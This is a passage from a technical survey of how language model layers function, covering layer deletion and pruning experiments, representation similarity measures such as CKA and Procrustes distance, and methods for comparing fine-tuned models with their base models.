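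## Removing and swapping layers to test the profile

Most of the profiles described so far do not show whether a model uses information at the depth where it is easiest to read. Researchers can investigate this by removing or moving a layer and measuring how the output changes. The results suggest that early, middle and late layers have different functions, but they are evidence against the idea that representations become steadily more abstract all the way to the output.

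### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, made two kinds of change to decoder models without retraining them. To delete layer ℓ, they set its additions to the residual stream to zero, so that

state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1

To swap two neighbours, they ran layer ℓ+1 before layer ℓ. Both layers still contribute, but each receives an input meant for the other.

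They tested deletions and swaps at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have 12 to 48 layers, on a million tokens of ordinary text. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions. That range cannot include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and spread the probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though not in GPT-2. In the middle layers, both changes did little harm, and swaps did less than deletions.

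The layers where meaning is easiest to read are also the ones a model can most easily do without. This need not conflict with the probing results, because deleting a layer removes only what that layer adds to the residual stream. If several layers each contribute to the representation of a topic, that representation survives the loss of any one of them. The experiment therefore shows that single middle layers are replaceable, but the model may still rely heavily on the information they hold collectively.

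### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues also used CKA to compare the layers within each model and found blocks of neighbouring layers that arrange texts in similar ways. They propose that decoders work in four stages, based on these blocks and the pattern of fragile layers. They looked for signs of each stage in 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models.

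| Stage | Proposed work | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joins tokens into words and names | First few layers |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Up to about the midpoint |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into likely next tokens | From the midpoint, strongest at about 0.85 |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely tokens | About the last tenth |

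To test for detokenisation, Lad and colleagues compared 16-token texts that end in a four-token word with texts that do not. In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, one attention head (a part of the attention step) moved information from the earlier pieces of the word to the last piece. Early layers also attend mostly to nearby tokens, and later layers do so less. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, object that this change may only mean that later layers attend to a wider range of tokens.

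The evidence for feature engineering comes from probes trained to classify whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. At those depths the logit lens gives a high-entropy next-token distribution, so Lad and colleagues conclude that the features exist before the model uses them to predict a token. But the lens works poorly on the middle layers of some models, and part of the entropy could arise because those layers represent information in a different format from the final layer.

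The third stage depends on an analysis of individual neurons in the MLPs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons appear from about the midpoint of the network, and as they become more common, the lens reading approaches the final output.

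To test whether prediction neurons work in groups, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 of them in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. This is only modest evidence that the neurons work together, because a probe with many inputs usually beats a probe with one.

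In the last layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the MLPs make their largest additions. To study these layers, Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the later half of the network made the output more confident than repeating an earlier block. Repeating a block at 80 to 90 per cent of the network's depth also improved benchmark scores.

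Interventions support the first and last stages of the scheme best. Deleting a layer from either of the two middle stages does little harm, so deletion cannot locate the boundary between them. The evidence for that boundary comes from probes, the lens and neuron weights. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate and say that one layer may take part in several stages.

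### Pruning the deeper layers

A few months earlier, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, had removed whole blocks of layers from models with up to 70 billion parameters. They chose the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions at the last token, measured by

angular distance = arccos(cosine of the two hidden states) / π

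The distance is 0 for identical directions, about 0.10 for a cosine of 0.95, and 0.5 for a right angle. The smallest distances were mostly between deep layers, but the final layer changed the hidden state a lot and was worth keeping.

"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" removed a block of layers from each model, then briefly fine-tuned the shortened model on web text, a step called healing. As more layers were removed, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed nearly constant up to a threshold and then dropped to chance. The threshold was 45 to 55 per cent of the layers for Llama-2, 35 per cent for Mistral 7B, 25 per cent for Phi-2 and about 20 per cent for the Qwen models.

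In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell as soon as any layers were removed. MMLU scores were not similarly fragile when the model wrote out its reasoning, so long answers alone do not explain the difference between the tests. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store much of the knowledge, while deep layers help with reasoning. If so, the deep layers might still hold the most abstract representations, and maths is the natural place to look for them.

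### Late layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues looked there, mostly using ten GSM8K problems and the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. They began with the size and direction of each layer's update, which is the sum of its attention and MLP outputs:

relative size = length of the update / length of the hidden state before it

direction = cosine between the update and the hidden state before it

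Suppose the hidden state is (10, 0). An update of (2, 0) has a relative size of 0.2 and a cosine of 1, and it strengthens the existing state. An update of (−2, 0) has a cosine of −1 and partly erases that state, while (0, 2) has a cosine of 0 and adds something new. As Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, the measure can miss new information. For example, (−2, 2) has a negative cosine even though it also adds something new.

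The relative size of the updates stays fairly steady in the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. Their direction changes at about the same depth as the drop. For most of the first half, the updates tend to erase parts of the hidden state, and from the middle onwards they tend to strengthen it.

To find out which layers depend on one another, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the update of each later layer changed:

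relative change = length of (normal update − changed update) / length of the normal update

Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers and measured how much the updates made by later layers changed. They took the largest change over all tokens and problems, so that even a rare dependence would show. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Late layers still mattered about as much as early ones for the current prediction. When a late layer was skipped only at earlier tokens, the computation at later tokens barely changed, except for a few layers at the very top.

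The weak dependence between late layers is good evidence against ever higher abstraction with depth, at least for these problems. If each layer built a more abstract representation from the one before, removing layer 50 should disrupt the layers after it. Logit lens readings also support this, since they begin to approach the final prediction at about the depth where the dependence weakens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. This could also explain why pruning lowers accuracy on GSM8K, where one wrong digit can make an answer wrong.

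Harder problems did not make the model use later layers more. Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, which, like the expected layer for BERT, is an average layer number, but weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. A small shift could have gone unnoticed, because there were only 20 examples per level and the score, unlike the centre of mass, does not subtract the lowest value. A second test replaced the hidden state of one token with an average one. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, including tokens from later steps, even though a step that needs an earlier result should be computed in a later layer.

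Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. This gives some support to comparing models by relative depth. But a linear map can have low error and still miss a small but important feature, so the larger model may also do some work that the smaller one does not.

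The architecture may explain the limited use of late layers. Each layer rescales its input before processing it, while the residual stream keeps growing, so later additions tend to be small relative to it. Larger weights could compensate, but standard training penalises them. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a related explanation, the curse of depth, in which this rescaling pushes deep layers towards passing on their input almost unchanged.

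Training also affects how a model uses its layers. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths problems used later layers for later steps, but fine-tuning a Llama model rarely had that effect. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that base, instruction-tuned and distilled Qwen 2.5 models all underuse their depth, but calls for better-validated measures of depth use.

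### Abstract reasoning in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used similar measurements to argue that abstract reasoning forms in the middle layers. While their main model, Qwen3-8B-Base, solved ten GSM8K problems, they recorded the length of every attention head's output at each generated token. For each pair of heads, they calculated how well the two lengths at one token predicted the two lengths at the next.

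They split this predictive information into several parts and used two of them. The preservation score measures information each head provides on its own, and the composition score measures information only the pair provides together. For example, if a later value depends on the difference between two lengths that usually rise and fall together, neither length alone predicts it well. Subtracting preservation from composition gives each head's orientation.

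Heads oriented towards composition were most common in the middle layers, and heads oriented towards preservation were most common in the outer layers. The direction of the updates fits this division, because outer layers tended to strengthen the existing hidden state while middle layers added something new or partly erased it. However, lengths do not measure content, so a high composition score does not by itself indicate abstract reasoning.

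The region's location varies between models. It spans the early to middle layers in Qwen3-4B and a broader early-to-middle range in Qwen3-14B. Zhang and colleagues report the same general pattern for Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned Gemma3-12B, with composition concentrated away from the outermost layers. This agreement is easy to obtain because they do not require the region to be at the exact centre. Within Qwen3-8B, the profile also depends on the measurement. The MLPs alone show a gradual change with depth, and adding attention produces a clearer peak in the middle to late-middle layers.

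In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested abstraction more directly, using sequences that follow the same rule in two vocabularies with no words in common, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a linear probe on each layer's update to recognise the rule in one vocabulary, then tested it on the other. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where CKA between the two vocabularies also rose. Because every word changes, word identity cannot explain the transfer.

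The last word became harder to identify from the updates at similar depths, although the hidden state may still have contained that information. Zhang and colleagues also found a lower intrinsic dimension in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues had found a peak. The samples differ greatly, as Zhang and colleagues used successive tokens from only 50 maths solutions.

They tested their interventions on maths problems. Skipping middle layers changed later updates more than skipping outer ones, even when they skipped a layer only while the model read the question. In Gemma3-12B, they also removed attention heads, either in order of orientation or at random. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the composition heads, more slowly in random order, and slowest when they started with the preservation heads.

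| Claim by Zhang and colleagues | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Middle heads combine information | Statistics of head activity |
| Middle layers redirect the hidden state | Geometry of the updates |
| Middle layers represent rules apart from words | Geometry and probes |
| Later layers depend on middle layers | Layer skipping and subtraction |
| Maths accuracy depends on composition heads | Head removal |

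The interventions are evidence that the middle layers matter for maths, but they do not show that the model uses the rule representations found with probes. Most composition heads are in the middle layers, so removing them first mostly removes middle-layer heads. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show whether a head's orientation matters apart from its depth.

These results are compatible with the robustness found by Lad and colleagues, who counted unchanged predictions on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues measured changes inside the network during maths problems, and a later update can change a great deal while the most likely token stays the same.

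### Inputs the layers never met in training

The main objection to all these experiments is that deleting a layer gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Performance may then drop because the input is unfamiliar, even if the task didn't require anything the deleted layer did. Lad and colleagues accept this for the first layer, writing that its deletion throws the rest of the network "off distribution". They argue that the network tolerates the loss of other layers because the residual stream offers many parallel paths to the same output.

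The objection weakens evidence of fragility much more than evidence of robustness. If a prediction stays the same after a layer is deleted, the unfamiliar input cannot have done much harm. The finding that single middle layers are replaceable therefore holds, but the collapse after deleting the first layer is weak evidence about what that layer computes.

Gromov and colleagues answer the objection with healing, which means fine-tuning the model after removing layers. They compared removing their chosen blocks with a simpler method, removing the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, the simpler method did badly on MMLU even when it removed few layers. After healing, both methods scored about the same, which suggests that much of the initial damage came from a mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut. They attribute the recovery to repair rather than new knowledge, but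 fine-tuning could also have taught the remaining layers to do some of what the removed layers did.

Csordás and colleagues used a gentler intervention, which Zhang and colleagues adopted. They subtracted one layer's update from the input of a single later layer and recomputed only that layer, so the disturbance could not build up through the network. In Llama 3.1 70B, this method revealed a few pairs of layers with strong direct links, some of them far apart. The altered input is still artificial, but its unfamiliarity alone does not easily explain why a few layers respond strongly and the rest weakly.

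## Methods for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

A base model and its fine-tuned version normally have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size, so researchers can compare them layer by layer. This comparison can address three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

| Question | Typical measurement |
|---|---|
| Do the two layer profiles have the same shape? | One curve per model, such as probe scores or effective rank |
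| Do the hidden states differ at a given layer? | Cosine similarity, mean shift, CKA or Procrustes distance between the models |
| Does the difference affect behaviour? | Exchanging layers or hidden states between the models |

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, made all three comparisons on the same models. The curves computed separately for each model were almost parallel, the direct measures showed a clear difference in the last layers, and swapping blocks of layers barely changed benchmark scores.

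These answers are compatible. Suppose fine-tuning rotates all the hidden states at one layer and adjusts the later layers to match. The hidden states would differ, but a new probe trained on each model would get the same score, and the output would not change.

### Four direct measures

For a direct comparison, a researcher runs the same n texts through both models and keeps one hidden state per text at each layer. Let bᵢ be the base model's hidden state for text i and tᵢ the tuned model's. Two measures compare them in their original coordinates:

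cosine similarity = average over all texts of (bᵢ · tᵢ) / (length of bᵢ × length of tᵢ)

mean shift = length of (average of all tᵢ − average of all bᵢ)

Cosine similarity ignores changes in vector length. The mean shift captures only movement that the texts' vectors have in common, so it is 0 if half of them move one way and the other half move equally far in the opposite direction.

The other two measures compare how the models arrange the texts relative to one another. The hidden states form two tables, B and T, with one row per text. Centring subtracts each column's average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear CKA, which is

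CKA = ‖BᵀT‖² / (‖BᵀB‖ · ‖TᵀT‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is equivalent to calculating the similarity of every pair of texts within each model and then comparing the two sets of similarities.

Procrustes distance rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. After centring, and after dividing each table by its own ‖ ‖,

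Procrustes distance = smallest possible ‖B − TR‖, where R is a rotation or reflection

The distance is 0 if the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation, reflection and overall size. Its maximum is √2, or about 1.41, though some papers report the squared distance, which goes up to 2.

CKA also ignores rotation and overall size. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately kept it sensitive to unequal stretching of different directions. They proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation cannot tell layers apart when each hidden state has at least as many numbers as there are texts, so such a measure would be useless with 290 texts and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

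### What each measure misses

Take four texts with hidden states of only two numbers, and suppose fine-tuning adds (0, 4) to all of them:

| Text | Base model | Tuned model | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 4) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 7) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (−3, 0) | (−3, 4) | 0.6 |
| 4 | (0, −3) | (0, 1) | −1.0 |

The mean shift is 4 and the average cosine is 0.3. However, CKA is exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is exactly 0, because centring removes the added vector. A researcher who reported only CKA and Procrustes distance would conclude that fine-tuning had not changed the layer, although adding the vector could change the output for every text. Cosine similarity usually falls, but it stays at 1 for a hidden state that already points in the direction of the added vector, as in text 2. Nearly constant shifts also occur in real fine-tuned models.

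Other changes affect the measures differently:

| Change to the hidden states | Cosine | Mean shift | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same vector added to all | usually falls | length of the vector | 1 | 0 |
| All rotated together | usually falls | usually above 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All doubled in length | 1 | length of the base average | 1 | 0 |
| One text in 1,000 moved very far | nearly 1 | distance / 1,000 | near 0 | near 1.41 |

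CKA also gives little weight to directions in which the hidden states vary only slightly. Suppose one direction accounts for 90 per cent of the variance and another for 10 per cent, and fine-tuning erases the second. CKA is still 0.99, while the Procrustes distance is 0.32. If the second direction encoded the subject's grammatical number, fine-tuning would have removed that information.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in CKA when they tested it on the last layer of BERT. They deleted principal components from the layer's representations, starting with the smallest, until the measured distance from the original exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the components. By then, the accuracy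 of a sentiment probe had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Procrustes distance reached its threshold at about 85 per cent, when the probe's accuracy was 70 per cent.

A low CKA can also exaggerate the difference between two sets of hidden states. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier's hidden states for 10,000 pictures and moved a subset of them without crossing any boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to about 0, although the same linear classifier labelled more than 90 per cent of the hidden states correctly before and after the move. Moving the hidden state of a single picture far enough also lowered CKA drastically.

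They then trained the classifier to keep its old outputs while its layers matched a CKA pattern of their choice, such as a picture of a Christmas tree. They could make the first and last layers look alike, or all the layers look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9 to 85.4 per cent.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not optimize for a CKA score, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. But a milder version could occur if fine-tuning moved all harmful requests away from other texts. CKA would then depend heavily on how many harmful requests the researcher had included.

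Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) used both Procrustes distance and 1 − CKA at seven relative depths. In all 190 runs with standard training, the two agreed on whether the change grew or shrank towards the output. This makes it less likely that the direction of the trend is an artifact of CKA. However, neither measure detects a constant shift, so a comparison also needs the mean shift or cosine similarity.

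### Shared and refitted probes

The direct measures compare whole hidden states and do not separate surface from abstract information. A probe narrows the comparison to one property. Researchers can train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model (a shared probe), or train a new one on the fine-tuned model (a refitted probe).

| Shared probe, compared with its base score | Refitted probe, compared with the base score | Likely meaning |
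|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The property is readable in much the same way |
| Lower | Same | It is still readable, but its direction or threshold has changed |
| Lower | Lower | It has become harder to read |
| Same | Higher | The tuned model holds readable information that the base probe does not use |

A layer profile from refitted probes answers the first of the three questions. The profile can stay the same even if fine-tuning has rearranged the representations in every layer, so refitted probes alone cannot show that the representation is unchanged.

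The choice of metric for a shared probe also matters. Suppose a probe labels everything above 0 as "harmful", and scores two harmless requests at −2 and −1 and two harmful ones at 1 and 2. If fine-tuning adds a vector that lowers all four scores by 3, the probe labels everything harmless and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. But the harmful requests still score higher than the harmless ones, so AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, stays at 1.

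Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. He applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model, which developers had fine-tuned on the output of a stronger one. The AUC values for Llama-3.1-8B illustrate how the choice of probe affects the conclusion:

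| | Distilled | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with its own probe | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| Successor with the shared probe | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Successor with a refitted probe | 0.930 | 0.948 |
| Rotation of the harmfulness direction | 35° | 24° |

For the distilled model, the shared probe suggests a slight loss and the refitted probe a slight gain. The loss of 0.011 is well within the margin of error (±0.023), so the shared probe probably still works about as well as before.

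Across all eight successors, the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the shared probe's AUC changed by no more than 0.027. A linear probe's output changes only with movement along its weight vector, so rotation into other directions doesn't affect it. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as prompt length, and found that distillation rotated them by similar amounts. A large angle is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has targeted a property. The angle also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Before scaling, a few coordinates with very large values dominated the cosines between directions, which ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within one model family.

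A shared probe can also transfer because it relies on surface cues, which are the same when both models are given the same text. Tsatsos tested this with a classifier given only the characters of the prompt. The base models' probes beat this classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on prompts whose alarming words occur in both classes, such as killing a person and killing a Python process, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on a second set of prompts. Some of the transfer may therefore have come from the wording of the requests rather than their meaning.

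A probe refitted to the fine-tuned model is not always more accurate than one transferred from the base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports tests of truth probes on Mistral 7B, using statements about Spanish–English translation. A probe trained on the base model was 88.8 per cent accurate when applied to the instruction-tuned model, while a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model was 84.1 per cent accurate. On most of the other statement sets, the two were nearly equal.

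Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, rescaled each model's hidden states using that model's own averages and spreads, then transferred probes in both directions. The rescaling removes any constant shift, so a drop in the score indicates that the direction itself has changed. Tsatsos kept the base model's scaling, which is the right choice for reusing a finished probe.

### The difference curve

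Summarising each profile in a single number before comparing them can hide where the change is. The six-layer base model from the first section, with a centre of mass of 0.68, might change as follows after fine-tuning:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tuned score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

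The tuned model's weights, again calculated by subtracting the lowest score from each score, add up to 2.4. The products of weight and relative depth add up to 1.72, so the centre of mass is 0.72, up from 0.68. The difference curve in the bottom row shows that only layers 5 and 6 changed. The last layer's score rose by half, and no layer's score fell. From the centre of mass alone, this change would look like a slight drift of the whole profile towards the output.

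Losing information near the input can produce the same centre of mass as gaining it near the output. If fine-tuning lowered the value at layer 2 from 0.3 to 0.1 and left layers 3 to 6 unchanged, the centre would again be 0.72.

The peak is no better here, since layers 4 and 5 now share it.

A difference curve shows the layers where the two models' scores differ, which are not necessarily the layers where fine-tuning changed the weights. The residual stream carries early changes forward, and a small change at layer 3 may become detectable only at layer 5. If the scores are selectivity values, a difference can also come from a change in control-task accuracy alone.

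### Exchanging parts between the models

Whether a difference affects behaviour is a separate matter, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, notes that little research has connected the two. Researchers can test the connection by building hybrids of the two models. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other. Activation patching works as it does between two prompts, except that the hidden states come from one model, the donor, and go into the other, the recipient. The effect is

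share transferred = (patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)

If the recipient scores 0.4, the donor 1.2 and the patched model 1.0, the patch has transferred 75 per cent of the difference (0.6 / 0.8).

Laubrock used both methods to study how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, stitching traced the change to weights in the early layers. But from the middle of the network onwards, patching transferred the change only at positions after the text, such as those of the question. Comparing hidden states only at the text's positions would therefore have missed much of what affected the answers.

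Probes classified negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as true or false almost perfectly in every model, both base and post-trained. Several base models nevertheless answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

Hybrids can fail because their parts do not fit together, an objection that also applies to deleting layers. Laubrock therefore also tested hybrids on statements that both versions judged alike, where a working hybrid should give the same judgment.

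### Controls

Both models have to process identical tokens. If each writes its own answer, the texts soon diverge, and the comparison mixes differences between the models with differences between the texts. Researchers can avoid this by having one model write a continuation and running the same tokens through both.

Chat templates complicate the comparison because they add markers for the user's and the assistant's turns that a base model does not normally receive. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) measured how much further late layers were from the final prediction in instruction-tuned models than in base models. On the same continuation, the gap was 1.181 nats (a unit of information) with the template and 0.549 without it, so more than half of the apparent effect of tuning depended on the template. Leaving out the template makes the inputs identical but gives the tuned model an unfamiliar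 format, so a careful study reports both conditions.

The result also depends on the choice of texts. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. Layers at the same depth matched throughout the network on web text, but not on instructions. A comparison on web text alone could therefore miss the changes that instruction tuning was meant to produce.

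The method of pooling a text's hidden states into one vector has to be the same for both models. Billa averaged over all tokens except padding, Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens, and Laubrock used the last position for most probes. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a change that affects only the end of the prompt, and can give too much influence to the first token, whose hidden state has an unusually large norm.

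Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds shows how much of a change is repeatable. If two tuned models are each 0.30 from the base model but only 0.05 from each other, fine-tuning has moved the layer in nearly the same way both times. If they are 0.40 from each other, most of the movement was specific to each run. Billa repeated the training with three seeds for two of the models and found the same overall pattern. Developers usually release only one tuned version, so researchers studying published models often cannot make this comparison.

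A noise floor comes from a comparison that should show no effect. For CKA, one option is to shuffle the texts in one model so that the rows no longer correspond. If D is the participation ratio of each centred table, the average score after shuffling is

√(D of B × D of T) / (n − 1)

With 290 texts, the floor of the similarity score is 0.07 when both models have a participation ratio of 20, but 0.52 when both have a ratio of 150. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses 200 shuffles to correct similarity scores, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also ties the floor to effective dimension rather than to the length of the hidden states.

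A base model and its tuned version usually score far above that floor, so the floor is little help in judging whether a drop from 1.00 to 0.97 is meaningful. A comparison between two training runs is more useful. For interventions, the equivalent baseline is a random change of matching size. When Zhou put the late MLPs of instruction-tuned models into base models, late-layer readings moved 0.327 nats further from the final prediction, compared with 0.003 for the random control.

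Confidence intervals computed by resampling prompts show how much a result depends on the particular texts tested. Tsatsos drew 2,474 prompts at random, with replacement, from a test set of 2,474 and recalculated the result. He repeated this 1,000 times and took the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. When two models are compared, each draw should use the same prompts for both, so that an unusually hard selection affects both scores. Related texts should be drawn together, because treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Laubrock therefore resampled whole groups, such as a newspaper article and the AI versions based on it. These intervals reflect only the choice of texts, so a second training run could still give a result outside them.

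## Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 and Mistral

Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model on prompts paired with suitable answers. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question and leaves the weights unchanged. If both methods bring a model to about the same accuracy, a difference in hidden states between the two versions is unlikely to mean that one is better at the task.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same questions

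In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared few-shot learning with fine-tuning in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and labels the options A to D. Each model answered with no examples, with up to five examples, and with no examples after fine-tuning on 1,065 or 1,439 other questions. On the full test set, Llama-3-8B got 62.1 per cent right without examples, 65.1 per cent with five examples and 64.8 per cent after fine-tuning.

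At each layer, they took the hidden state of the prompt's last token for every question and looked for clusters. For N questions, the density around a hidden state is

ρ = k / (N · V)

where V is the volume of the ball that just reaches the k-th nearest neighbour, with a k of 16. That volume depends on the dimension, so they first estimated the intrinsic dimension with GRIDE. Every local peak in density starts a cluster, and each other question joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour of higher density. If a peak is not significantly denser than the densest point on the border with another cluster, the two clusters merge. The method needs no labels and no preset number of clusters.

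Doimo and colleagues then compared the clusters with the questions' subjects and answer letters. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts the pairs of questions on which clusters and labels agree, either by putting both questions together or by keeping them apart:

ARI = (agreeing pairs − agreeing pairs expected by chance) / (all pairs − agreeing pairs expected by chance)

It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

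| Match between clusters and labels (ARI) | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, early layers, five examples | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Answer letter, late layers, five examples | below 0.05 | 0.35–0.40 | below 0.05 |
| Answer letter, late layers, fine-tuned | about 0.25 | about 0.45 | about 0.20 |

When Llama-3-8B was given five examples, more than 80 per cent of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 came from one subject. Without examples, the match between clusters and subjects was below 0.27, and fine-tuning left the early clusters similarly mixed. Fine-tuning affected the second half of the network, where four or five large clusters grouped the questions by answer letter.

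In the two smaller models, fine-tuning sharpened information about the answer letter, which is the next token, but did little for information about the question's subject, which is an abstract property. The early grouping by subject may be partly a surface effect. The examples came from a set with only five per subject, so if they matched the question's subject, as is usual for MMLU, all the five-example prompts on one subject contained the same five questions. In Llama-3-70B, prompting grouped the late hidden states by answer almost as well as fine-tuning did, so this grouping does not require changing the weights.

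Late layers also changed most during fine-tuning. In Llama-3-8B, the share of nearest neighbours common to the base and fine-tuned models fell from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. Doimo and colleagues therefore suggest that efficient fine-tuning methods should give later layers more trainable capacity.

### The last layers of OLMo 2

Zhao and colleagues compared official base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The OLMo 2 models have 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. For the comparisons between models, the researchers took 1,000 texts from each of seven benchmarks and averaged the hidden states over each text.

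Zhao and colleagues chose OLMo 2 and Mistral to isolate supervised fine-tuning, but their survey of models wrongly lists OLMo-2-Instruct as trained only with supervised fine-tuning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes two further training stages for it, one based on preferences between answers and one that rewards verifiably correct answers. Versions of OLMo 2 from the end of the supervised stage also exist. If Zhao and colleagues used the Instruct versions instead, their results for OLMo 2 include the effects of all three stages.

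In the 32B model, which has 64 layers, the CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 (a relative depth of 0.88) and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift was below 1 for most of the network, then rose to over 12 within the last five layers. Part of this jump may come from scale, because hidden states become much larger near the output and the mean shift is not adjusted for their length. But cosine similarity drops at the end too, so the hidden states also change direction.

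With a CKA of 0.94, the two versions still arrange the texts in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues report that the differences hold across random seeds (p < 0.01), but each comparison involves only one pair of released models.

### Effective rank before and after tuning

When Zhao and colleagues calculated a profile for each model separately, the base and tuned curves were almost the same. One of their measures was effective rank, which is essentially the dataset entropy expressed as a number of directions. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the table of hidden states, which measure how far the texts extend along each independent direction, then

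pⱼ = σⱼ² / (sum of all σ²)

effective rank = e^(−Σ pⱼ · log pⱼ)

Similar curves for effective rank and dataset entropy are therefore one finding rather than two.

In OLMo 2 13B, the reported effective rank is about 0.05 through the middle layers and falls below 0.01 in the last fifth. Effective rank cannot be less than 1, so these values must be rescaled. If Zhao and colleagues divided by the number of texts, 1,000, the values correspond to about 50 directions in the middle layers and fewer than 10 at the end.

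The two models can have the same effective rank while CKA shows a difference, because effective rank depends on how much the texts vary along each direction and not on which text lies where. A rotation cannot explain both results, because it would leave CKA unchanged as well. An exchange of emphasis can. In this invented example, the first number represents topic and the second represents format:

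| Text | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Question about law | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Instruction about law | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Question about medicine | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Instruction about medicine | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

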